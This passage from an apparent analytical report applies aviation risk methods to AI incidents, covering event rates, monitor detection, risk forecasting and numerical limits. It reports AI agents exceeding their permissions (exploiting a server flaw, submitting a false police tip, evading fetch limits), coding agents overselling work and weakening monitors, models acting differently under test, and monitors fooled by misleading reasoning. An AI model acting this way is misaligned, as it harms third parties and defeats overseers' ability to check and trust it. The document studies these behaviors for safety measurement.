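Here w is between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this a power prior. Suppose the old version of a model completed 10 million runs without a certain event, and the new version has completed 100,000. The rule for zero events gives these 95% upper bounds on the rate:

| Weight on the old version | Effective exposure | Upper bound on the rate |
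|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 million runs | 1 in 3.4 million |
| 0.1 | 1.1 million runs | 1 in 370,000 |
| 0 | 100,000 runs | 1 in 33,000 |

The safety claim could be a hundred times stronger or weaker depending on w. The analyst can base w on how well the event rate before each earlier update predicted the rate after it. A change to a menu's wording might justify a weight near 1 if nothing in the causal chain depends on the menu. Removing a filter that had been blocking the event would justify a weight of 0.

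Events from an old version of a system should get the same weight as exposure from that version. Suppose the old version had two events in a million runs, and the retrained version has had none in a million. A developer who dropped the two events as fixed but kept the old runs would claim two million runs without an event. Only the million runs of the new version support the claim that the fix worked. The same rule applies to the third 787 battery that overheated.

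### The chance of noticing an event

In TARAM, the factor for undetected defects lowers the forecast, because mechanics repair the cracks they find. An AI monitor that blocks an action before it happens has the same effect. A monitor that reads the records afterward cannot undo the event, but it determines how many events the developer knows about:

Events found = rate × exposure × chance of detection

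If a developer finds four events in a million runs and its monitors detect one event in ten, the best estimate is 40 events. If the same monitors detect no events in a million runs, the upper bound on the rate is 30 per million runs instead of three, because they have in effect checked only 100,000 runs.

The chance of detection is difficult to measure. One method is to run a monitor on incidents that investigators already understand. Anthropic did this with its three main break-ins and found that the classifiers that block dangerous actions in some of its products would have stopped two. The exact 95% confidence interval for two out of three is 9% to 99%. A different set of monitors, which read the model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation. Such tests tend to overstate a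 monitor's detection rate because they can include only incidents that someone has found.

A developer can avoid that bias by planting invented incidents in the records and counting how many the reviewers find. It can also compare two separate reviews. Suppose one review finds 20 events and another finds 15, with ten in common. The first review found two-thirds of the second's events, which suggests that its 20 events are two-thirds of a total of 30. Together the reviews found 25, so about five are still missing. This method works only if the reviews miss events independently. If both rely on the model's written reasoning, the same misleading explanation could cause both to miss an event, and the estimate of missing events would be too low.

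The search of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents again. That is reassuring but limited evidence, because a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

The search also shows how false alarms can far outnumber real incidents in a count. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. If Claude had wrongly reported an incident in one of every 10,000, it would have produced about 920 false reports alongside the four real ones, and people would have had to check them all.

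Sometimes a developer accumulates exposure with no event detection in place. Anthropic's contractors had about 133 million exchanges with its models for which the system did not log flagged traffic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### The false police tip and other unintended actions

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on October 9, 2026, describes four kinds of behavior by Claude models: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, reaching data behind a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic presents the cases as examples and describes the impact of those identified "to date" as minimal. Readers cannot calculate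 a rate from a list of examples, even if they know the total number of runs.

The best-known case shows that an event can go unnoticed for a long time. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented witness account through a Philadelphia police form about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to make up and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred the model from logging in, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms.

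The police email system treated the tip as spam, and nobody there knew about it. Anthropic found it in its own test records 72 days later, on September 28. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the company had been reviewing old transcripts since July, starting with the cybersecurity tests and ending with tests it considered lower-risk. That order was sensible for finding the worst cases first, but it delayed the discovery of events in the lower-risk tests.

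Delays like this make recent figures look better than they are. A count of July's events made in August would have left out the tip. Insurers have the same problem with accidents that have not yet led to a claim, and they add an allowance based on past delays. An AI developer could do the same once it had recorded the delay for enough events.

To turn the tip into a rate, an analyst would need to know how many web pages the model visited in that test. The number of pages with a form the model could have used to mislead somebody would be a better denominator, since the model could not have sent a false tip from any other page.

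The event count can be just as uncertain. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, one in May and 19 in August, according to press reports that Novaknown summarizes. An analyst could count 20 events, or two if the August applications had a common cause. In a related test, Claude was supposed to stop before the final step but submitted the form anyway, which Anthropic says happened "several times".

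### Published event rates

A few sources do give rates. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarizes the system card, or safety document, that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview. It reports that Anthropic's monitoring of past use found that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses) and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%.

These percentages look tiny partly because they are measured per completion. If an agent run has 200 completions and the events are independent, a rate of 0.01% per completion means that about 2% of runs have at least one event. If the events cluster, with ten in each affected run, only about 0.2% of runs do. A reader who knows only the rate per completion cannot tell which figure is closer.

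In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) counted whole sessions. Zhang's team at Transluce, an AI oversight lab, studied about 8,600 real sessions in which people used coding agents, some from a public dataset and the rest from Transluce's own work. A language model judged each session against a written rubric for overselling, in which the agent makes its work sound more complete or better checked than it is, and for monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens the review of its work without permission. The team counted a case as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences.

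Severe monitor evasion occurred in 1.9% of the public sessions and 0.0% of Transluce's own sessions. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the public sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's. Both rates were more than ten times higher in the public sessions, so a rate from one group of users can be badly wrong for another. Zhang warns against comparing models with these data, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

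The 0.0% is also less precise than it looks. The sample had 3,671 sessions, so even a count of exactly zero would be compatible with a true rate of 0.08%, or about one session in 1,200.

### Forecasting events from tests

A developer would prefer to know a behavior's rate before release, but tests can be too small to reveal it. A behavior that occurs once in a million queries will probably not appear in a test of 10,000, yet will occur about a thousand times in a billion.

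*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the elicitation probability, the chance that a particular query produces the behavior. It takes the highest probabilities among the test queries, estimates how the maximum grows with the number of queries, and extends the trend to the number expected after release. Wu and Hilton (2024) made a narrower forecast, of the chance that a model would produce one specific fragment of text in response to artificial prompts.

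Measuring the probability of a dangerous answer to each query gives more information than counting dangerous answers. Suppose one query in 10,000 has a 1% chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the rest have none. A tester who sends 10,000 queries once each has a 1% chance of seeing a dangerous answer. A tester who can measure the probability for each query has a 63% chance of including at least one risky query, which would stand out. If the behavior is an exact piece of text, the tester can calculate its probability from the model itself. For a broader behavior, the tester has to send the same query many times, which removes much of the advantage.

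The researchers forecast behavior over up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. At that ratio, a test of 10,000 queries supports a forecast for 10 million, a small fraction of the transcripts Anthropic searched after its break-ins. The forecast also assumes that queries after release resemble those in the test. A new group of users, or one determined attacker, could make that assumption false.

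Models can also behave differently in tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared agents' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use, where agents doing long tasks came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models did worse in the tests.

Telling a model what the test was for changed the results substantially, while telling it only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Success moved in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose on their own tended to have the largest gaps.

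For these models, a forecast from test results would have overstated the rate of failure in use. Other tests have understated the risk. Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had not led it to expect misbehavior as severe as the break-ins. A developer could correct for the gap by measuring the ratio between test and real-use rates, but it would have to do so again for each new model, and it would need enough events in real use to estimate the ratio.

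### What the reporting laws ask for

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report must include the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The law does not require the developer to state how much people had used the model. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours and requires similar information.

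The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but does not specify a measure of use either. The closest provision is in the EU's voluntary code of practice, under which companies are to describe related patterns from their monitoring, such as data on near misses.

These laws would not provide a complete count of events either. California's definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the false police tip probably would not qualify. Aviation reporting rules also leave out exposure, but the FAA can usually get flight hours from other records.

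US rules for driverless cars have the same gap. Companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes its miles voluntarily. Other companies do not, and IIHS says this makes it impossible to know how often their vehicles crash.

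### Waymo's crash rates per mile

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
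| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo can compare its event rate with a human baseline more easily than developers of chatbots and agents can. A mile is the same unit for a person and a machine, the car's sensors record collisions, and the company must report any crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag. The human crash rate comes from police reports and official mileage estimates. A similar baseline for coding agents would require the rate at which human programmers oversell their work, and few employers are likely to have measured it.

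To match human driving to its own, Waymo uses human crash data from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It counts crashed vehicles per mile because counting crashes would be misleading. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, the record has one crash in 200 miles. If a Waymo travels 100 miles and hits somebody else's car, its record has one crash in 100 miles. The Waymo would look twice as dangerous, although each vehicle crashed once in 100 miles.

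Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes, assuming that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports on an independent IIHS analysis of a shorter period, which found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. In Austin, however, Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers.

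The comparison covers only surface streets in cities with little snow, and it cannot adjust for the time of day. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the result does not show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver. The serious-injury figure compares about three Waymo crashes with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. Allowing only for chance variation in the Waymo count, the reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo says 271.3 million miles is still too few for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes.

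Waymo also combines data from all its software releases, because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes to analyze. It relies on a separate safety assessment before each release. Suppose a new release drives five million miles and doubles the rate of injury crashes. About 3.4 such crashes would be expected at the old rate, and it would take eight or more to show a statistically significant increase at the usual 5% level. The doubled rate would produce eight or more only about 36% of the time. A developer that updates an AI model every few weeks has the same problem, and will usually have far fewer than three of the rarest and most serious events to count.

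## Estimating the chance that an AI incident leads to serious harm

An AI developer can estimate how often its systems take unauthorized actions by dividing the number of those actions by the amount the systems are used. This frequency is the first factor in a TARAM calculation. The developer still needs the conditional probability, which here is the chance that one unauthorized action leads to serious harm, and a measure of how severe that harm would be.

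FAA engineers base both the fatal injury ratio and the conditional probability on history where they can. The fatal injury ratio comes from past crashes. For the conditional probability, the FAA wants engineers to start with service records and test results. If they have none, they can use certification data, simulation or expert opinion, and only then their own judgment.

### What can replace the accident record

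Few AI incidents have led to serious harm, so an analyst has much less history to draw on. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, write that data on harm with a direct link to AI systems are scarce, which makes any model of the risk hard to check. How scarce depends on the harm:

| Harm | Existing record | What an analyst can estimate from it |
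|---|---|---|
| Crashes of driverless cars | Crash reports and miles driven | Frequency and severity, though not yet for deaths |
| Ransomware and fraud | Losses that victims, police and security firms report | Severity, and a baseline without AI |
| Unauthorized actions by AI agents | Developers' own logs | Frequency, but not yet the chance of serious harm |
| Biological attacks | Very few attacks | A loose upper bound on the rate |
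| Permanent loss of human control over AI | None | Nothing without expert opinion |

Ransomware existed long before capable AI, so an analyst can start from the yearly losses without AI and estimate how much AI adds. The record is incomplete, though, because attackers publish little about their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

Ten years without a certain kind of biological attack would put the 95% upper bound on its rate at 0.3 per year, by the rule of three for zero events. That bound rules out very little, and it comes from years when attackers had no help from capable AI.

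To estimate severity, an analyst needs some equivalent of the fatal injury ratio. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adapts the method banks use to estimate loan losses. It multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by its "blast radius", the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars the action can reach. Severity is lower if people are likely to notice the damage and able to undo it. Unlike an airplane crash, the deletion of a database is often reversible, because the company can restore the data from a backup. A developer can measure the blast radius in advance by listing what each agent's accounts can open.

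### Worked example: 1,500 unauthorized actions

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer finds six unauthorized actions in 2 million agent runs, none of which did serious harm. It expects 500 million runs next year:

Expected unauthorized actions = 6 ÷ 2 million × 500 million = 1,500

Suppose experts agree only that the chance of serious harm from one such action is between one in a million and one in 1,000:

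Low forecast = 1,500 × 0.000001 = 0.0015 serious outcomes

High forecast = 1,500 × 0.001 = 1.5 serious outcomes

The chance of at least one serious outcome during the year ranges from about 0.15% (one in 670) to 78%.

The count of six is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval implies roughly 550 to 3,300 actions next year, a sixfold range, compared with a thousandfold range for the conditional probability. The estimate of the rate will improve without special effort, because after a year with 1,500 actions the developer would know it to within about 5% either way. Measuring the conditional probability would therefore narrow the forecast most.

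Waiting for more incidents is a slow way to measure the chance that one leads to serious harm. At 95% confidence, six harmless actions are compatible with a chance as high as 39%. To show with the same confidence that the chance is below one in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 actions in a row without serious harm, which would take two years. If the true chance were one in 1,000, the developer could expect about three serious outcomes in that time. Showing that the chance is below one in a million would take 2,000 years.

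Splitting the causal chain into steps and measuring each one separately is faster. Suppose serious harm requires that the agent's accounts reach a critical system, that nobody stops or reverses the action in time, and that the damage then becomes serious. If the probability of each step, given the earlier ones, is between one in 100 and one in ten, the product is between one in a million and one in 1,000, the same range as before.

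The developer could stage 1,000 unauthorized actions on copies of critical systems and count how many get past its staff and monitors. If 50 do, the 95% interval for that step is 3.7% to 6.5%. It could also check what the agent's accounts could open in 1,000 runs where an agent met a restriction. If the accounts could open a critical system in 30 of those runs, the interval is 2.0% to 4.3%. Together, these measurements would narrow the forecast from a thousandfold range to a 37-fold one, from 0.011 to 0.42 serious outcomes. Most of the remaining uncertainty is in the last step. The best evidence for that step may be cases in which human employees or intruders misused the same kind of access.

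The true value could fall outside the measured range if the staged actions don't resemble real ones, or if the agents that get around restrictions have unusually broad access.

A developer can also start the analysis closer to the harm, as TARAM allows, by measuring how often a model takes a severe action such as deleting a production database. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses importance sampling for this. The method alters a model so that it misbehaves more often, then weights each bad run by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the altered model deletes the database in one run in ten, and each of those runs is 100,000 times as likely as with the original model. The original model's rate is then one in a million.

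The estimate can be badly wrong if the altered model rarely misbehaves in some of the ways that the original does. The method also works on only one prompt at a time. It measures only the model's action, so the developer would still have to find out whether anyone would undo the damage.

### Models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, has led several attempts to estimate a whole chain of this kind. The pilot study *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) covered one step, the chance that criminals who had already tricked their way into a large company would create and deploy working malware. Professional forecasters had put that chance at 25% without AI.

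The experts looked at five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. The fastest human team took seven minutes on the easiest and five and a half hours on the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that task was the hardest their AI model could solve. They gave a first answer, discussed it in one of two groups, and then revised it. Of 20 experts invited, seven answered every question. Their estimates were 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

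Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the method to whole attacks. They modeled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments, with one formula:

Yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The first two factors give the number of events, the third is a conditional probability, and the fourth is severity. The team took baseline figures from police, security companies and case studies. They split the chance that an attack succeeds into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' tactics. They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model with a given benchmark score.

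Human experts made estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability, or 50 values. For each value they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible figures, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two figures. They then discussed their answers online and revised them.

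For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates by role-playing five invented experts, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. A Monte Carlo simulation combined the estimates. Each run drew all its factors from a single expert, so that an expert's consistently high estimates stayed together.

With the best AI models of autumn 2025, expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest rise for amateur phishing. It was below the baseline for government espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The team attributes these lower estimates to the simulated experts' prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and to their ranges, which were narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's.

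Narrow ranges can greatly lower an estimated average. If 99 attacks in 100 cost $1 million and the last costs $1 billion, the average is about $11 million. An estimator who describes only the typical attack would put it at $1 million, about 90% too low. Part of the fall in the two scenarios may therefore be an error of the method, and the team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

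*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) modifies a method from nuclear power and spaceflight in which analysts combine the failure rates of a system's parts. A neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates, so assessors instead list what an AI system can do, what it knows and what it has access to, and trace paths from there to harm. They place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than giving precise values, and write down the assumptions behind each choice. If three factors each have a tenfold band, the product has a thousandfold range, as in the invented example, but using bands at least makes that range visible.

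### How far the experts disagreed

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that the estimates of the pilot's two expert groups differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. That is more than the effect the experts attributed to the AI models of the time, which was five to ten points.

In the larger study, the experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability that starts at 25% can at most quadruple, while the number of attackers has no such limit. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of their quantities were up to 70% lower. Across the whole ransomware model, the human experts' estimates of the increase in damage could be more than ten times as high as the simulated ones.

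The experts' stated confidence was not a reliable guide either. An expert whose estimate is far from the group's average has reason to give a wide range, and some did, but for others the width of the range was almost unrelated to the distance from the average. One expert gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently without noticing the baseline.

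Lorenz and Fritz (Fritz also worked on SaferAI's cyber models) tested whether panels of language models could replace human panels. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers. To check accuracy, they had the models predict how often various AI agents succeed on three hacking benchmarks, where the true rates are known. The two strongest models were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, most of that skill disappeared.

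The test supports using such panels to estimate quantities close to existing data. It gives less support for estimating the chance that an incident ends in serious harm, because no benchmark has the true answer. The models' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark, so an analyst should not treat them as confidence intervals.

One disagreement came from the wording of a question. In the ransomware study, experts saw that 30% of victims pay and that the amount is $550,000 when they do. The question asked for the amount paid, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started with the product of the two figures, $165,000. With a clearer question, one panel came within 6% of the human median. Multiplying the $165,000 by the payment rate again would be the same kind of double counting that TARAM warns about.

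*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, describes another problem with using AI models to simulate experts. The models that make the estimates have the same design as the systems under assessment, and more capable models might bias the results. A panel of models is easy to rerun, but agreement among models with similar training is weaker evidence than agreement among people with separate experience.

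### Attackers who adapt

Unlike metal fatigue, which does not respond to inspections, attackers change their methods when a defense works. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* warns that adversaries work to invalidate any historical estimate of how often harmful actions occur. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models describe one likely attack against one assumed defense. SaferAI's cyber models leave out defenders' possible use of AI because the team expected attackers to adopt it faster. The cyber models also assume that attackers can get past AI safeguards, which may overstate the damage.

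The main reply is to forecast over short periods and recalculate often. The FAA similarly ranks fixes by the risk over the next 90 days. Adaptation also matters less for accidental harm, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, because no one is searching for a way around the safeguards. This second argument is weaker for agents that keep trying after a restriction stops them. Wisakanto and colleagues note that an AI system can itself discover ways to fail that its designers never considered.

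New versions cause a related problem, because a more capable model can do more damage with the same unauthorized action. SaferAI's risk models account for this by tying each estimate to a benchmark score. When a new AI model comes out, an analyst looks up the estimates for its score instead of calling the experts together again. This stops working once models solve every task in the benchmark, because any stronger model would get the same estimate, however much more damage it could do.

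### Copies and safeguards that fail together

Every copy of an AI model has the same weights, so thousands of agents can make the same mistake on the same day. Under the high forecast of 1.5 serious outcomes, the chance of none is 22% if the outcomes occur independently. If they come in batches of 100 because one trigger affects many copies, the expected number is still 1.5, but the chance of none is 98.5% and the chance of about 100 at once is 1.5%. TARAM's fleet risk is an expected value, so it would be the same in both cases.

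A design error in an airliner, like a flaw in an AI model, is present in every copy, and the FAA still uses an expected value. But the trigger, such as a faulty sensor, usually affects one airplane at a time, so the authorities have a chance to ground the fleet before the next crash. A single malicious web page could mislead thousands of AI agents within an hour. For AI systems, an analyst would therefore need to report the largest number of failures that one trigger could plausibly cause, along with the expected number.

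Safeguards can fail together for similar reasons. Suppose a harmful action has to get past three safeguards, each of which misses one action in 100. If they fail independently, one action in a million gets past all three. If one miss in ten has a cause that defeats all three, such as misleading reasoning that every monitor reads, about one action in 1,000 does. Uncertainty about whether safeguards fail independently could therefore account for the whole thousandfold range in the invented example.

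According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models assume that their inputs are independent, and this assumption is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Modeling the dependencies takes a lot of work, since ten inputs have 45 pairs.

SaferAI's team avoids part of the problem by asking experts for the chance of each step given that the attacker succeeded at the previous one. As with TARAM's causal chains, this works only if the experts take the earlier success into account. Tying every step to a benchmark score also captures some of the link between an AI model's abilities.

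Estimating the combined probability directly, as aviation usually does, may suit AI better than modeling each link. The developer could test all three safeguards together with 3,000 staged actions. If the combined miss rate were one in 1,000, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one action would get through. If it were one in a million, the chance would be 0.3%. The test would therefore very likely expose a miss rate of one in 1,000, though it could not prove a rate of one in a million.

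Dependence matters less when an analyst adds the probabilities of different risks than when they multiply the failure probabilities of safeguards. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out a safety case for a company called RobotCorp, with the claim that the probability of harm without human malice is below one in 20,000. It allows one in 40,000 for scheming by an AI agent and the same for mistakes. If both limits hold, so does the total, whether or not scheming and mistakes are related, but it is hard to show that either limit holds.

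### Aviation's own reliance on judgment

People who defend numerical estimates for AI can point out that aviation also relies on guesses, so having to guess about an AI agent is no reason to give up on calculation. The FAA's forecast for the 737 MAX depended on a guess about how many crews would respond correctly, and the result of the FAA's capacitor example depends on a guess about fire. Murray, Barrett and colleagues add that a number is easier to prove wrong than a phrase such as "significantly higher". If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, its makers have to look for the mistake.

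But the FAA guesses only where it lacks records. In the capacitor example, the frequency, the burn-through rate, the exposure and the share of people who die all came from data. In SaferAI's cyber models, the baseline came from data, but people or language models had to guess how AI would change nearly every factor. Engineers also learn from airplane accidents where they were wrong. There are no catastrophic AI accidents to learn from, and Jackson and colleagues write that a risk model "never validated against outcomes cannot be shown to be valid".

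Such models are still useful for deciding what to fix first. Two models can give different estimates of total damage and still show that the same safeguard would reduce it most. Jackson and colleagues consider this agreement more important for many decisions than the accuracy of the total. However, workshop participants thought that many current methods cover only a small part of the ways harm could occur and so give a lower bound on the risk, which an analyst cannot use to show that a system is safe.

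### Harms with no record

Probability estimates for harms that have never happened come almost entirely from opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if current practice continued. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they all depended on the same underlying event, it could be as low as 10%.

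The definition of a catastrophe also covered very different events, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars by some estimates, so an expert could reasonably expect a loss of that size without expecting mass deaths. An analyst would need separate probabilities for mass deaths and for financial losses.

Opinions about extinction and similar outcomes vary even more. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of language models with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The researchers' answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. TARAM uses the mean, so an analyst following it would start from a figure about three times the median. The middle 90% of the language models' answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%.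 This closer agreement may reflect similar training data more than better knowledge.

Breaking an AI catastrophe into steps does not by itself produce a usable probability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lets a researcher score the pathways by which AI might cause a disaster, but the scores have no calibrated link to the disaster's probability. Linking them would take a separate probability model and evidence to support it.

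Some harms are hard to quantify even though they happen often. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives discrimination and human rights violations as examples. An analyst can count the applicants whom a biased hiring system turned away, but there is no agreed way to weigh those rejections against a stolen database or a death.

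## Setting numerical risk limits for AI

FAA engineers compare a calculated risk with a guideline, such as three expected deaths over a fleet's remaining life. An AI developer that estimates expected harm has no such number to compare it with, because neither the EU's code of practice nor any leading developer's safety policy sets a limit on the probability of a given amount of harm.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), an early argument for such a limit, distinguishes it from two measures that are easier to apply. A compute threshold covers any model trained with more than a set number of calculations. A capability threshold covers any model that can do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. For example, it might cap how many percentage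 points an AI system may add to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

A company could compare its risk estimate with the limit before each release. It could also use the limit to set capability thresholds, by working out which capabilities would push the risk over it. Koessler and colleagues prefer the second use for now, because capability tests are much more reliable than risk estimates.

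The argument for a numerical limit depends on four premises:

- Different harms can be expressed in a common unit.
- People can agree on a tolerable level.
- A limit leads to better decisions than estimates alone.
- Someone has the authority and the means to act when a system exceeds it.

### What developers and the EU use instead

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI developers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They were free to define these thresholds by capability, and they have mostly done so.

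Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to proceed with a model, according to the summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, explains that providers choose how much risk to accept but must define measurable risk tiers, based on capabilities, in advance. They therefore can't loosen their standards just before a release.

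The developers' thresholds in this table come mainly from a July 2026 comparison, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, by Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026):

| Document | What triggers action | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Capability tiers that each provider defines | No common limit |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Capabilities rated High or Critical | Size of a severe harm, but no probability |
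| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Help to attackers that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | None in the threshold |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Help with chemical or biological weapons; faster AI research | A doubling of the pace of research, but no probability of harm |
| California and New York laws | A risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Size of the harm, but no probability |

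OpenAI describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) still scores OpenAI's framework 0% for a fully quantitative risk tolerance, because the framework does not assign a probability to any specific risk.

Vague wording makes thresholds hard to enforce. For example, Jackson and colleagues say that "meaningful uplift", a common phrase for help with biological weapons, correctly identifies a concern but gives no way to measure it. The risk categories also differ between companies. In April 2026 OpenAI rated its GPT-5.5 model High for cyberattacks and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in six of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks.

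### A common unit for harm

Koessler and colleagues suggest measuring risk in deaths or dollars. Without a shared unit, a company may accept far more risk from one capability than from another and never notice.

Anterola and colleagues tried this for cybercrime. Using much the same formula as SaferAI's cyber models, they estimated the yearly damage with AI, subtracted the damage expected without it, and scaled the result by how freely people can use the model. They estimated that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to a baseline of about $500 billion. To keep the added damage to their reference point of $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public access gives them.

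The researchers state that most of these inputs are their own assumptions. The estimate also implies that cybercrime would rise by about 14%, which nobody could confirm because the baseline could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

A single total also mixes harms that people regard differently. About $50 billion of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing and other high-volume crime, while the $1 billion in California's law refers to one incident. A society could reasonably tolerate a steady $1 billion a year of small frauds but not a one-in-1,000 chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, even though both have an expected cost of $1 billion.

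Regulators deal with this by setting more than one limit. The FAA has separate guidelines for fleet and individual risk, and many other regulators distinguish accidents that kill one person from those that kill many. A common unit therefore works for deaths and for money, as long as nobody adds everything into one figure. It is less useful for biological weapons, where Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support a number, and for harms such as discrimination that have no agreed unit.

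### Agreeing on a tolerable level

According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators have set risk limits by looking at the risks people already accept, copying other industries, or weighing costs against benefits.

Copying limits from other industries is the most common method, but it works badly for AI. Many regulators limit any one person's risk of death to one in a million per year. If the 8 billion people whom AI systems could affect each faced that risk, about 8,000 would die every year. Other industries also disagree with one another. A survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found that the acceptable chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion.

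Weighing costs and benefits is difficult too. Maritime regulators estimated the benefits of shipping from company revenue, but much of the value of AI, such as the value of scientific discoveries, may never be reflected in a developer's revenue.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that society has to settle "How safe is safe enough?" before anyone can set thresholds. It says governments have largely skipped that discussion, and AI promoters have filled the gap with arms-race reasoning that lowers safety standards. But Koessler and colleagues argue that companies already answer the question implicitly whenever they release a model, so its difficulty is a reason to start early.

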